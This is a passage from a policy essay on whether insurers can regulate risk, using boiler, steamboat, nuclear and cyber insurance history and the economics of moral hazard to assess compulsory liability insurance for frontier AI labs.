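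Neither Fitch nor Risteen gives separate explosion rates for insured and uninsured boilers, but a rough comparison is possible. ASME estimates that the United States had about 100,000 boilers in 1890, so about 200 explosions a year works out to one for every 500 boilers. Hartford's prices and claims in 1909 imply one total loss for every 3,000 years of cover. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that an insured boiler was six times safer.

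This comparison probably overstates Hartford's success. The figures are nearly twenty years apart, and boilers improved in between. If a typical claim came to half the sum insured, one loss in 3,000 years would mean one claim in 1,500 years, and the gap would shrink to a factor of three. Hartford also refused the worst boilers, and careful owners were probably more likely to buy its service, so the insured group would have had fewer explosions even without any inspections after the first.

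Meier's town and country figures have the same weakness. Big manufacturers in towns could afford good boilers and trained attendants, while a farmer might run an old portable engine for a few weeks a year. Hartford's list for 1880 also suggests that care mattered, since 47 of the 170 explosions were in sawmills and other woodworking plants, where Fitch suspected poor care. Insurance may have contributed to the difference between the two groups, but money and skill would have contributed too.

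The defects that inspectors found are better evidence that their visits helped. Hartford judged 22,077 defects dangerous in 1915. If only one in a hundred of these would otherwise have caused an explosion, repairs prevented about 220 explosions that year, more than the whole country recorded in 1887. Nobody knows the true share, and some owners would have found the defects themselves. But even a much smaller share would amount to many explosions, so it is hard to believe that inspection achieved nothing.

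Explosion counts are missing for the years after the code. ASME says equipment built to the code has an outstanding safety record but gives no numbers. Any later improvement would have several causes. By 1900 steel had replaced wrought iron in boiler drums, and in the 1930s makers introduced welded drums and X-rayed the welds, which reduced the need for riveted seams. Fitch expected electricity to replace many factory boilers. But better materials were partly a result of inspection, because both Hartford and the government had pressed makers to improve them.

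The Massachusetts rules did not end boiler explosions in the state either. In December 1910, a boiler at an ice plant near Pittsfield exploded and killed 17 people, according to newspaper reports collected in US Deadly Events' *Boiler explosion, Morewood Lake Ice Company, south of Pittsfield, MA*. The plant's engineer, who died, had reportedly told his son that the boiler was not fit to run.

### What public inspectors achieved

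Steamboats offer a test of government inspection, and the early results were poor. Meier dates the federal service to an act of 1852, which required makers to stamp their boiler plates but set no penalty for not doing so. In 1860 Scientific American counted 80 deaths from steamboat explosions, plus 45 in a late accident at Baton Rouge, and still called this much better than any earlier year under the new law. The steamboat *Sultana* exploded in 1865.

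Congress then strengthened the law. From 1872 a maker who stamped a plate falsely risked a $2,000 fine and two years in prison. In 1877 the service placed testing machines in its ten districts and told inspectors to test plates before anyone built a boiler from them. Meier's figures cover deaths from all kinds of steamboat accident:

| Period | Deaths | Steamers | Steamers per death | Passengers per death |
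|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1858 to 1860, as printed | 721 | 1,687 | 2.3 | 138,700 |
| 1868 to 1878 | 365 | 3,645 | 10 | 821,600 |
| 1878 to 1888 | 213 | 5,344 | 25 | 2,347,400 |
| 1901, passengers only | 150 | 9,253 | 62 | 2,042,357 |

Meier concluded that inspection had made travel seventeen times safer by the 1880s. The evidence that travel became safer is convincing, but it doesn't support such a precise figure. Multiplying the deaths by the passengers per death gives almost exactly 100 million, 300 million and 500 million for the first three periods, so the passenger totals look like round guesses. Meier also treats the first period as a decade. If it ran to 1868, its 721 deaths cannot include those on the *Sultana*, where more than twice as many people died. Collisions and fires also caused many of the deaths, so boiler inspection cannot explain the whole decline.

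The figures for 1901 relate more directly to boilers. Escaping steam killed one passenger in 13.9 million that year, or about 22 people. In 1860, when far fewer people travelled by steamboat, explosions killed at least 46 passengers. Meier admired the service but also criticized it. The boiler makers complained of antiquated laws and arbitrary rulings, and found that the inspectors lacked the power to keep up with modern practice unless Congress rewrote the law.

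Locomotives are a cleaner case because most had no boiler insurance. Railway Wonders of the World, a popular account, put American locomotive explosions at about one a week. In February 1911, Congress made it unlawful to run a locomotive in interstate traffic unless its boiler was safe (U.S. Congress, 1911). The act required railways to inspect their own boilers and created a corps of federal inspectors. Fitch, writing for insurance actuaries, credited these rules with the fall in explosions and had little reason to flatter the government.

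*Running Out of Steam* (2007), a study of the federal locomotive bureau, supports that view with evidence from a longer period. It finds that inspection sharply reduced defects through the 1920s, partly because it made railway staff maintain engines as their employers would have wanted. The bureau won compliance largely by stressing the benefits to the railways. But the gains came at a high cost and stalled after 1932.

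Britain combined private inspection with public inquiries after explosions. A report by the Board of Trade, the government department responsible, describes four formal investigations. In three of them, the court blamed people connected with the boiler and ordered them to pay costs totalling £780. An owner could face a public finding of fault as well as a claim for damages. Fitch thought boiler casualties were higher in the United States than in England, and blamed American haste and the rapid growth of industry. But England's boiler insurers were also older, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of insurance from the effect of the inquiries.

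Government inspectors could evidently make boilers safer without insurers. In factories, though, insurers had developed the staff, methods and much of the technical knowledge before most states were willing to legislate. Insurers could do little about boilers whose owners did not want them involved, and they only advised boiler makers on lap joints. Hartford had given that advice at least seven years before the Brockton explosion, and the national code came ten years after the explosion.

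## When does insurance make the insured safer?

Hartford's records cannot show how much safer insurance made its customers' boilers, and studies of other kinds of insurance have the same problem. The useful comparison is between an insured firm and the same firm without insurance, which would still have to pay for its accidents until its money ran out. A car insurer that gives a discount for a tracking device reduces moral hazard, but its customers might have guarded their cars even better without insurance.

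Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue are the best-known optimists. In the version of their argument published by the Cato Institute, they point out that a government agency often inspects only a small sample of what it regulates and does not bear the cost of bad rules, while a court learns only what the two sides tell it. An insurer has to pay for its own mistakes. It can also put a price on each precaution and let customers choose, whereas a regulator usually requires the same thing of everyone.

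They add that an insurer can profit from precautions that no single customer would pay for. For example, thieves steal fewer cars when any car might carry a hidden tracker. An owner who buys a tracker gets little of that benefit, but a company insuring thousands of cars gets much more.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are sceptical, partly because, as Trout reports their argument, once an insurer has paid to make a customer safer, a rival can offer that customer a lower premium. Suppose an insurer spends $6 million on a programme that cuts a customer's expected losses by $4 million a year. It keeps the $4 million in the first year. At renewal a rival quotes a price based on the lower risk, and the insurer must match it or lose the customer, so it never recovers the other $2 million. The customer may also decide it is now safe enough to go without insurance. Hartford at first had no American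 rival to undercut it.

Abraham and Schwarcz also object to treating deductibles as a safety tool, because a customer who bears the first $500 of every loss is uninsured for that $500. Trout accepts this reasoning but replies that even a small deductible can change behaviour by more than its size suggests.

Trout has a commercial stake in AI insurance but concedes much of the sceptics' case in a framework published in December 2025. The framework starts with an imaginary firm that can pay for any harm it causes, understands its risks and faces courts that work perfectly. Such a firm already takes the right amount of care, so insurance can only leave its behaviour unchanged or make it worse. Insurance can therefore improve safety only where something distorts a firm's decisions, such as a lack of assets, fierce competition or overconfidence. Whether an insurer would correct the distortion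 depends on the customer, the kind of risk, the kind of insurer and how much competition the insurer faces.

### What an inspection is worth

Suppose a safety measure costs $100 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $40 billion loss from 1% to 0.5%. Society's expected loss falls from $400 million to $200 million a year, a saving of twice the measure's cost. Whether the firm adopts the measure depends on how much of that saving it receives. The table assumes that a full-cover premium equals the expected loss, with nothing added for expenses.

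| Situation | Yearly saving from the measure | Worth $100 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $200 million | Yes |
| Uninsured firm with $10 billion in assets | $50 million | No |
| Fully insured firm, price reflects the measure | $200 million | Yes |
| Fully insured firm, price ignores the measure | Nothing | No |

The uninsured firm can lose only $10 billion, so it undervalues the measure. With full cover, the firm bears none of the loss and pays only the premium, which falls from $400 million to $200 million if an inspector confirms that the measure is in place. If the insurer can't tell whether it is in place, the firm pays $400 million either way. Insurance has then made matters worse, because the firm has no financial reason to buy even a $40 million measure that achieves the same reduction in risk, which it would have bought if uninsured.

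An insurer can improve on this with imperfect information. Let *A* be the firm's assets, *L* the possible loss and *f* the share of the reduction in risk that the insurer recognizes in its price. A measure that lowers the chance of the loss by *d* saves the uninsured firm *dA* in expected losses and the fully insured firm *fdL* in premiums. Insurance strengthens the firm's incentive only if *f* is greater than *A*/*L*, which here is one quarter. The insurer would have to recognize at least half of the reduction to make the $100 million measure worth buying.

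If the firm had $40 billion or more, it could pay for the whole loss itself, and even a perfect insurer could give it no more incentive to prevent the loss than it already had. The argument for insuring the richest AI developers therefore needs a reason other than a lack of assets.

Partial cover can be enough. With $20 billion of accurately priced cover, the measure would cut the premium by $100 million. A $40 billion accident would still bankrupt the firm, so the firm would still gain the original $50 million from making one less likely. The total benefit of $150 million is enough to justify the measure.

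### What studies of insured firms and drivers have found

Some of the clearest evidence for compulsory insurance comes from Texas, which passed a law in 2001 requiring oil and gas drillers to insure against damage beyond what their own assets could cover. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers based premiums on a driller's ability to pay for environmental damage and on its safety history. Using state records, *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that small drillers broke noticeably fewer water-protection rules in the two years after the law than in the two years before, while large drillers showed no meaningful change.

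The arithmetic predicts this, because small drillers were the most likely to escape their bills through bankruptcy. But safer drilling was only part of the improvement. Many small firms cut production, the ones with the worst records left the market, and larger firms with better records took over most of the lost output. Texas could easily do without its worst small drillers, but forcing out one of a handful of frontier labs would be a much bigger step. The labs that could most easily afford the premium would also not necessarily be the most careful.

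Firms can also escape liability by selling the asset that creates it. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman followed American oil and gas wells as they changed hands. Wells that earned little were especially likely to pass to firms with lower revenue. They went on producing similar amounts, but their new owners were less likely to plug them, which leaves a risk of pollution. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* puts the usual cost of plugging at $20,000 to $180,000 per well. Some buyers may run old wells more cheaply, but a sale can also leave the cleanup with a company that will go bankrupt instead of paying. A lab could likewise try to escape liability by moving a risky project into a company with few assets, so a duty to insure would have to follow the project.

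The evidence on whether pollution insurance makes firms more careful is mixed. Trout cites Yin, Kunreuther and White's 2011 paper on fuel tank leaks among the evidence that insurance reduces large pollution risks. For small and frequent pollution, Trout cites Chen and colleagues (2022), who found that liability insurance in China sometimes weakened firms' care more than it improved it. Another Chinese study, by Shi and colleagues (2023), found a weak improvement at best.

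Trout thinks this pattern reflects the size of the risk, because insurers examine large policies individually and sell small ones on standard terms. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. This is plausible, but the tank study and the Chinese studies also covered places with different laws, regulators and insurers, and any of these differences could explain the pattern.

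Research on drivers gives a better idea of what monitoring adds. Cohen and Dehejia (2004) found strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful. Jin and Vasserman (2021) studied American drivers who let their insurer monitor them for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to volunteer, and they became 30% safer once monitored.

The two findings are compatible because an ordinary car insurer knows little about how its customers drive until they have an accident, whereas a monitored driver can earn a discount by driving carefully. But the 30% figure comes from drivers who volunteered to be monitored, and those who refuse might respond differently.

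The monitoring study also shows how comparing volunteers with other drivers can exaggerate an insurer's influence. If ordinary drivers have ten accidents a year per hundred people, and the volunteers had eight before monitoring, a 30% reduction brings the volunteers down to 5.6. Comparing the two groups afterward would suggest that monitoring prevented 4.4 accidents, when it prevented only 2.4. Hartford's apparent sixfold advantage is probably exaggerated in the same way.

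Ben-Shahar and Logue also cite evidence that insurance for workplace injuries has improved safety, especially at larger firms. Insurers adjust each employer's premium according to its past claims, a method that depends on accidents happening regularly. A lab might go ten years without a catastrophe and then have one, so an insurer could learn almost nothing from its claims record and would have to assess its precautions directly. None of these studies involves losses of billions of dollars from one event, so they can offer only limited guidance about such losses.

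### Why mutuals and specialists do better

According to Trout, nearly all the best-known cases of insurers regulating successfully involve mutuals. When a mutual saves money by preventing accidents, the savings go back to its policyholders. The policyholders also know their own trade, so it is harder for one of them to hide poor practice, and they can put pressure on a careless member whose accidents would cost them all money. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* notes that scholars argue much less about mutuals than about commercial insurers.

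Even the sceptics accept that specialists can reduce losses. A company that insures only one industry can justify employing engineers who understand it, as nuclear insurers do and as Hartford did with boilers. At a general insurer, a new and unusual risk may be assigned to someone who is already overworked.

It also helps if the insurer has few competitors, because few companies can then copy its work. Trout cites Gebhard Kirchgässner's research on housing insurance in Switzerland as evidence that monopoly insurers invest more in prevention. Kidnap insurance is another example. If kidnappers know that insurers pay generously, they can demand higher ransoms and may kidnap more people. Insurers have worked hard to prevent this, and scholars attribute their success partly to the small number of companies in the market.

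Competition is most harmful when insurers are chasing new business. They cut prices, and a customer who dislikes an inspector's demands can easily switch to a less strict insurer. When cover is scarce, an insurer has more money for prevention and more power to insist on it. A monopoly would avoid much of this cycle, but it could cause other problems under the wrong liability rule.

### When lawyers are cheaper than safeguards

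A liability insurer can save more by helping a lab avoid blame than by making it safer. In the earlier example, the lab has a 1% chance each year of causing a $40 billion loss. If a court applying a negligence rule would find the lab careless in half of such cases, the insurer's expected payout is $200 million a year. For $20 million, lawyers could arrange the lab's records and procedures so that a court would find it careless in only a quarter of cases, saving the insurer $100 million. The safety measure, which costs $100 million, would also save the insurer $100 million on its own, but only $50 million after the lawyers' changes. An insurer that cared only about money would therefore hire the lawyers and skip the safety measure, leaving the lab as dangerous as before.

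Under strict liability, the legal work loses most of its value, and the safety measure saves the full $200 million. Lawyers could still dispute whether the lab caused the harm, so the rule would also have to specify who is responsible.

Insurers sometimes choose the cheaper option. Shauhin Talesh (2015), whose work Trout cites, found that companies insuring employers against discrimination claims focused more on teaching them to avoid lawsuits than on making the workplace fairer. Critics make a similar complaint about cyber insurers.

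A negligence rule could cause a further problem if one insurer covered the whole industry. Courts often judge carelessness by comparing a company with the usual practice in its trade. The insurer would gain by bringing the worst lab up to that level. But if it paid for research that produced a better safeguard, every lab that had not yet adopted the safeguard might look careless, and the insurer would owe more. Trout concludes that under negligence a monopoly insurer might raise the lowest standards without raising the highest, and might even oppose improvements. It could still support stricter standards if the overall risk were very high or hard to predict. Strict liability removes most of this conflict, so it matters more for a monopoly insurer or an industry-wide mutual than for insurers in a competitive market.

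### What distorts care at frontier labs

In a 2024 paper, Trout argued for compulsory insurance partly because labs could not pay for a catastrophe. A year later, Trout changed position and called the new conclusion a surprise. In the later article, Trout considered whether each company could survive a sudden $20 billion bill, roughly the most Trout thinks commercial insurers could cover. Based on mid-2025 finances, the technology giants easily could and many start-ups could not, but OpenAI was hard to classify. Although investors valued it at $300 billion in March 2025, it had reportedly lost $5 billion the year before, and its survival would depend on whether investors put in more money after a disaster.

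Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. This is a reasonable guess, but it also weakens the case for relying on premiums. If $20 billion at risk would not change how a lab behaves, a yearly premium of a few hundred million probably would not either. An insurer would have to rely on the conditions it sets for cover and its power to refuse it.

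Trout thinks the race between labs distorts their decisions more than a lack of assets does. Competition already encourages labs to make their chatbots more reliable, because that wins customers. Work to prevent a disaster that may never happen brings in no customers and takes money and staff away from the next model. Start-ups are under extra pressure because they may run out of money if they fall behind. In Evans and Gilpatric's model, a firm takes too little care if it mainly fears failing through poor profits, but may take too much if it mainly fears a ruinous lawsuit.

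Trout's evidence of neglect includes reports that leading labs rushed tests for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI's decision to disband the team working on control of future superhuman systems. In a survey of machine-learning researchers by Grace and colleagues, 70% said that AI safety research should get more priority. This supports Trout's claim only indirectly, because the survey measures opinions about the whole field, not any lab's spending.

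Trout concedes that accurate premiums alone would not correct the effects of the race between labs, because each lab would weigh the same costs and benefits as before. An insurer could help by setting minimum safeguards for every lab it covered, since it has no stake in which of them wins. This would prevent the worst shortcuts but would not produce the ideal amount of care. Evans and Gilpatric are more doubtful about insurance in general and think firms in financial trouble need more assets. Trout replies that they overlook everything an insurer can do besides set a price.

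Safety research has the same copying problem that insurers face. A lab pays the whole cost of the research before it knows whether the idea will work, and its rivals can then use the result. A single insurer covering all the major labs would benefit if a discovery prevented a loss at any of them, so it would have more reason to pay for the research. It would probably fund better tests and ways of controlling existing models, but Trout doesn't expect it to fund entirely new ways of building AI that have no bearing on its customers' products.

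The labs also share a reputation. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island damaged the whole American nuclear industry, and the industry's operators responded by setting up a joint body to inspect one another. An AI disaster could likewise hurt labs that had nothing to do with it. Each lab benefits from the others' caution whether or not it is careful itself, so each is tempted to do less than its share.

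This danger would remain even if every lab had good intentions. Suppose five labs each have a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous model is safe to release. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one lab errs is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. An insurer covering all five could require a second opinion before any of them released a model. The nuclear operators accepted that kind of supervision only after their accident, and rival labs may be just as slow.

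Finally, Trout expects overconfidence to be common in a young industry led by founders used to taking risks. The lab that moves fastest may be the one that most underestimates the danger. Insurers tend to charge more when they are uncertain, which would give a lab a reason to produce evidence that its safeguards work. Like the labs, insurers would have no record of AI catastrophes to learn from, and Trout admits that this makes the risk hard for them to estimate. Trout claims they would still have an advantage, because someone at the insurer would have the job of thinking about disasters, which the lab's managers have every reason to put off. But an overconfident lab is also the least likely to think it needs insurance, so a voluntary market could miss the labs that most need inspecting.

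## How do nuclear insurers inspect power plants?

Federal law has required operators of commercial reactors in the United States to carry liability insurance since 1957, when the industry was new and nobody knew what a serious accident would cost.

Insurers were reluctant to cover nuclear reactors. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021) explains why in a chapter to which insurers contributed heavily. Car insurers can calculate premiums from thousands of past crashes, but reactor insurers had few customers, no accidents to learn from and a worst case larger than anything they had ever covered. They therefore relied on judgement to set premiums, and they still do.

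Insurers responded by forming a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), in which each member takes a fixed share of every policy. In 1956 the pool offered $60 million of cover. Until then, insurers had never offered more than $15 million to any other American industry.

The power companies were wary too, because a bad accident could cost far more than $60 million and they would owe the rest. Congress addressed both fears in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. It capped the total liability for an accident, required operators to buy as much private insurance as they could get on reasonable terms, and allowed the government to pay part of the damages.

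### Who pays after an accident

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors. The table uses the current figures from the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | ANI's members, for the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Payments after the accident | Owners of all 95 participating reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
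| Surcharge | The same owners, up to $7.9 million more per reactor | $0.75 billion |
| Total | | About $16.3 billion |

Without the surcharge, the total is $15.5 billion, the figure the Congressional Research Service (2025) gives. Owners pay almost nothing for the second layer until an accident costs more than $500 million. They then pay in instalments, which in 2020 were limited to about $20 million a year for each reactor. The total also caps liability. If the damage is greater, Congress has promised only to consider whether to provide more.

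Most of this money would come from operators, not insurers, and the operators' layer has grown much faster. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) put the two layers together at about $660 million, of which private insurers then supplied $160 million. The insurance pool offered $60 million in 1957, worth $546 million in 2019 dollars, but its limit in 2019 was only $450 million. Cover fell in real terms even though insurers had become more comfortable with the risk, since ANI's members kept 66% of each policy in 2019, up from 31% in 1998, and passed on the rest. An insurer that began covering frontier labs with small limits could not count on experience alone to raise them.

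The Act also channels the cost of an accident to the operator. Someone harmed by a release of radiation does not have to work out whether the operator, a valve maker or a maintenance contractor caused it, because the operator's policy covers anyone who may have contributed to the release, except the federal government. Ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

This arrangement helps insurers as well as victims. If every supplier bought its own nuclear policy, one accident could lead to claims on dozens of policies, and insurers would offer less cover on each. With one policy per site, insurers know the most they can lose there and can offer more cover.

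For a severe accident, the insurers and operators also give up most of their legal defences, including the defence that the operator was careful. The result is strict liability, although victims must still prove that the accident caused their injuries.

### What ANI's engineers look for

Inspectors at American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) include engineers, people with backgrounds in nuclear operations, and health physicists, who specialize in protecting people from radiation. According to ANI's *Engineering for Safety*, they visit plants to gather information for setting premiums and to recommend ways to make losses less likely or less severe. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* adds that ANI shares its inspection reports with policyholders. ANI has a monopoly on the liability insurance it sells to plants, so an operator that dislikes a recommendation cannot switch to another insurer.

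Seth Breitmaier, who directs one of ANI's engineering teams, describes how ANI assesses plants in *The Atomic Effect* (2026), a podcast by the insurance broker WTW. Before covering a new plant, ANI's engineers, underwriters and claims staff review the technology and the site. This can take months if earlier work contaminated the land, because ANI must be able to tell old contamination from new. Under the older of two licensing routes, ANI usually issues a $1 million policy during construction, then follows the plant for years as its safety programmes develop.

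At a working plant, the inspectors check how the operator monitors releases into the air and groundwater, handles and ships radioactive waste, prevents fires and prepares for emergencies. They also check how the operator trains workers, controls contamination and measures each worker's radiation dose.

Breitmaier gives these inspections two goals: preventing claims and ensuring that ANI can defend itself against those that arise. The second goal helps explain why inspectors pay attention to monitoring. Most nuclear liability claims have come from workers, or from neighbours who blame a plant's normal, lawful releases for an illness or damage to property. Some recent claims concern exposures in the 1960s. An operator with good records can show what dose a person received, and careful monitoring may reveal a leak early. But much of this work has little to do with preventing a meltdown.

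Inspection results can affect the premium through the site's Engineering Rating Factor. Breitmaier says an operator that fails to deal with hazards properly may get a worse factor, which can raise its premium, or may become uninsurable. According to Arceneaux and colleagues, ANI compares each reactor's operating history with those of the other reactors it insures. It considers releases, unusual events and the reactor's record with regulators, then gives a credit or adds a charge. The reactor's size and location usually affect the premium more than this adjustment does.

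The amounts are small. In 2025 the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million. ANI sets aside roughly three-quarters of this, or $825,000, to pay claims, and after ten years returns part of it, depending on the whole industry's losses. In 2018 it returned 92% of what operators had paid into this reserve in 2008. At that rate the operator would get back $759,000, and the cover would cost $341,000.

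Suppose, for illustration, that a bad rating added 30% to the premium, or $330,000, and that a 1,000-megawatt reactor sold its electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour. The reactor would earn $40,000 an hour and cover the extra cost in a little over eight hours. A charge of that size might embarrass a plant manager, but ANI's power to refuse cover must matter far more to the company.

*Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (Gudgel, 2023) presents evidence that nuclear premiums are related to key measures of safety. Gudgel's dissertation, *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety* (2022), also examines pollution and healthcare cybersecurity, and concludes that insurance can improve safety at firms using new technologies. It is plausible that insurance has made nuclear plants safer, but a link between premiums and safety does not by itself show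 this. ANI uses a reactor's operating history to set its price, so operators of safer reactors would pay less even if none had made changes because of their insurer.

### What changed after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The insurance pool's adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and asked them to return whatever they did not spend, and some did. The pool also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages and later settled a class action over local economic losses. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, the pool had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million available.

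Insurers continued to cover nuclear plants after the accident. They raised the limit to $160 million that year, and the industry's total premiums rose from $20.3 million in 1979 to $23.0 million in 1980. *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* concludes that private insurers' implicit estimates of the risk were more accurate than the government's. If so, this undermines the Act's assumption that insurers left to themselves would overestimate the danger.

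Liability insurance did not pay to clean up the reactor itself. The NRC worried that an operator might be unable to afford the cleanup after an accident, and it now requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance on each reactor site for stabilizing and decontaminating it. The only current provider is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by the power companies. NEIL also covers income lost during long shutdowns, according to Data Center Post, and in 2019 it reinsured 27% of the risk on ANI's liability policies. The power companies therefore share several kinds of loss from one another's accidents.

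In December 1979 the operators also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that sends teams to inspect each plant's staff, equipment, procedures and management. Taylor and Wolak (2012) explain in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* that operators feared one more accident could close the whole industry. The head of Detroit Edison told other chief executives, "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." By 2010 INPO had carried out more than 1,200 plant reviews, an average of over sixteen per plant.

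### How peer ratings and insurance support each other

INPO cannot fine an operator or shut down a plant. Much of its influence comes from a private annual meeting, where it practises what one chief executive called "management by embarrassment". Its president shows the chief executives how every company scored. Those with the best scores receive praise and a plaque, and those with the worst have to discuss their problems in front of their peers.

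At first INPO sent its written reports to the whole industry. Chief executives worried about the consequences, and the reports became so tactful that they lost much of their value. INPO now gives each full report only to the plant's owner. INPO's own chief executive says this has made discussions more candid, but the public cannot check whether INPO was tough enough.

INPO's best-known test came at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where its inspectors found managers unwilling to enforce proper standards and, a year later, found serious problems again. INPO's president wrote to the chief executive and met the company's leaders, with little effect. INPO then formed an industry panel, which criticized senior management so harshly that the company's board pushed the top managers into early retirement. Their successors made the changes, and the plant's safety and reliability improved.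 *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* notes that INPO had also shared its unheeded warnings with the NRC, so the company had to worry that the NRC could close the plant.

The NRC requires operators to carry on-site insurance, which they can currently buy only from NEIL, and NEIL requires its members to join INPO. In practice, operators must therefore accept INPO's inspectors. Jack Devanney, who writes about nuclear power and thinks highly of INPO, says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The membership requirement gives INPO leverage over operators whether or not a good grade lowers their premiums.

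INPO's work helps the insurers in return. Breitmaier says ANI reviews INPO's findings when available and follows the NRC's assessment of whether a new plant is ready to run. This saves ANI, a small team, from repeating work that others can do in more depth. But if the NRC and INPO both miss something, ANI may miss it too.

Fear of losing the whole industry was probably a stronger motive for creating INPO in 1979 than financial liability. Devanney traces INPO's creation to the Price-Anderson Act, because the second layer of coverage made every operator an insurer of the others. That financial motive looks weak for 1979, since even in 1987 the operators' layer came to only about $500 million, or a few million dollars per reactor. It has become much more serious since then, and a company with twenty reactors could now owe more than $3 billion for another company's accident.

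### Doubts about the nuclear record

Critics regard the liability cap as a subsidy. The economist Anthony Heyes argues that the Act has largely relieved individual operators of responsibility for off-site damage. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S.* (2016) adds that pooling leaves operators no reason to consider the particular dangers of their own plants.

The arithmetic supports much of this criticism. If a company with one reactor caused $15 billion of damage, it would pay $158 million towards the second layer, about 1% of the damage. The owner of a perfectly run reactor would pay the same amount. ANI does charge more for a poor operating history or a crowded location, so "no reason" is too strong, but the extra premium is tiny compared with the possible damage. A better reply to the criticism is that an accident would also destroy the operator's own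 reactor and probably its managers' careers. INPO relies on those motives more than on the premium.

Defenders also point out that without a cap, a company could still lose no more than its assets, and victims might get less than they would from the present fund. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* therefore recommends setting a cap well above what the company could pay and requiring the company to insure up to that level. In 2020 the American fund was larger than the private funds of the next ten countries combined. But the fund's size doesn't answer the objection that the public would bear losses above the cap. Radetzki and Radetzki, in *Private Arrangements to Cover Large-scale Liabilities*, find that governments in wealthy countries regularly take on the top layer of such losses, which they consider a subsidy.

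The insurers' contribution is also hard to separate from the government's. When Taylor and Wolak wrote, the NRC had about 4,000 employees and an annual budget of $1 billion. ANI describes its inspections as a supplement to those of the NRC and INPO.

Reactors have become more reliable. In the early 1970s American reactors produced less than half of the electricity they could have generated at full power all year, and by 2010 the figure was almost 91%. Unplanned shutdowns became less common after Three Mile Island, with the largest improvement at plants that had previously had the most, as one would expect if INPO was putting pressure on the worst operators. But the NRC also changed its oversight after the accident, larger companies took over many plants, and new pricing rules rewarded operators for keeping reactors running. Taylor and Wolak consider INPO a major factor but do not measure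 its share of the improvement, and they do not list insurance as a cause.

*The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry*, a report from the industry's trade association, NEI, says that modelled risk fell by a factor of three to seven over twenty years. Researchers have to rely on models because there have been so few accidents. American reactors have run for about 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island (about 100 reactors for roughly 45 years) without another accident on that scale. If the true rate were one such accident in 2,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing none in that time would still be about 10% (e^−2.25). At one in 20,000, it would be about 80%. The record therefore fits the lower rate better but does not rule out the higher one.

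### From reactors to AI models

Like nuclear operators, frontier labs share a reputation, face losses larger than their insurers would pay, and are few enough for their chief executives to meet in one room. An AI version of INPO could therefore put some of the same pressure on labs, and compulsory insurance could make it hard for a lab to refuse to join.

The fear of a shared disaster may be weaker among AI labs, though. Taylor and Wolak point out that countries could close their reactors because they had other ways to generate electricity, while banks could expect to survive a crisis because the economy depended on them. The more that businesses depend on AI, the more labs will resemble banks. Regulated prices also limited what a power company could gain by taking risks, and labs face no such limit. Because labs compete on the same technology, they have more to lose than utilities did by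 sharing what they learn.

The small number of labs also makes it harder to share the cost. Raising $15 billion takes $158 million from each of 95 reactors but would take $3 billion from each of five labs.

The biggest practical difference from inspecting AI models is that a reactor stays in one place for decades, and its operator cannot run it without a licence from the NRC, a large public agency. The insurers' engineers can return to the same equipment, compare it with dozens of similar reactors and use the NRC's findings. Frontier labs have no equivalent licence, and they can copy a model to another data centre. Even with seventy years of experience, ANI needs extra time to review an unfamiliar reactor design. If an insurer took as long to review a new AI model, the lab might replace the model before the review finished.

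## What have cyber insurers done for security?

Cyber insurers, who cover losses from hacking, data theft and computer failures, already face several of the problems they would meet at a frontier lab. Unlike a reactor, which stays much the same for decades, a company's computer systems change all the time, and criminals keep finding new ways into them. Companies in every industry also depend on the same few operating systems and cloud providers.

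Cyber insurance began in the mid-to-late 1990s. It grew after 2002, when California became the first state to make companies tell residents about thefts of their personal data. People who received these notices sued, and companies bought insurance to pay for the lawsuits. Global premiums rose from less than $1.5 billion in 2013 to about $16 billion in 2025, according to *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), a report for the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body.

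The American government hoped that cyber insurance would improve security. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security invited experts to Washington to discuss how to make the market grow faster. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) explains that insurers were expected to learn from claims which safeguards worked and offer discounts to companies that adopted them. Insurers could also revise their requirements at every yearly renewal, while a regulator might take years to change one rule. The paper concludes that the market grew but did little to improve security.

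### How an underwriter examines a network

Most cyber insurers start by asking applicants, in a long questionnaire, whether they encrypt their data, install software updates promptly and have a plan for responding to an attack. Some insurers also run technical checks, and each method misses different weaknesses.

| Method | What the insurer can learn | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Which safeguards the company says it has | Badly configured encryption, or old accounts that the safeguards don't cover |
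| Outside scan | Weak points visible from the internet, such as exposed ports and outdated software | Internal networks, backups and plans for keeping the business running |
| Inside scan | Unpatched software and other weaknesses within the network | How staff would respond to an attack |
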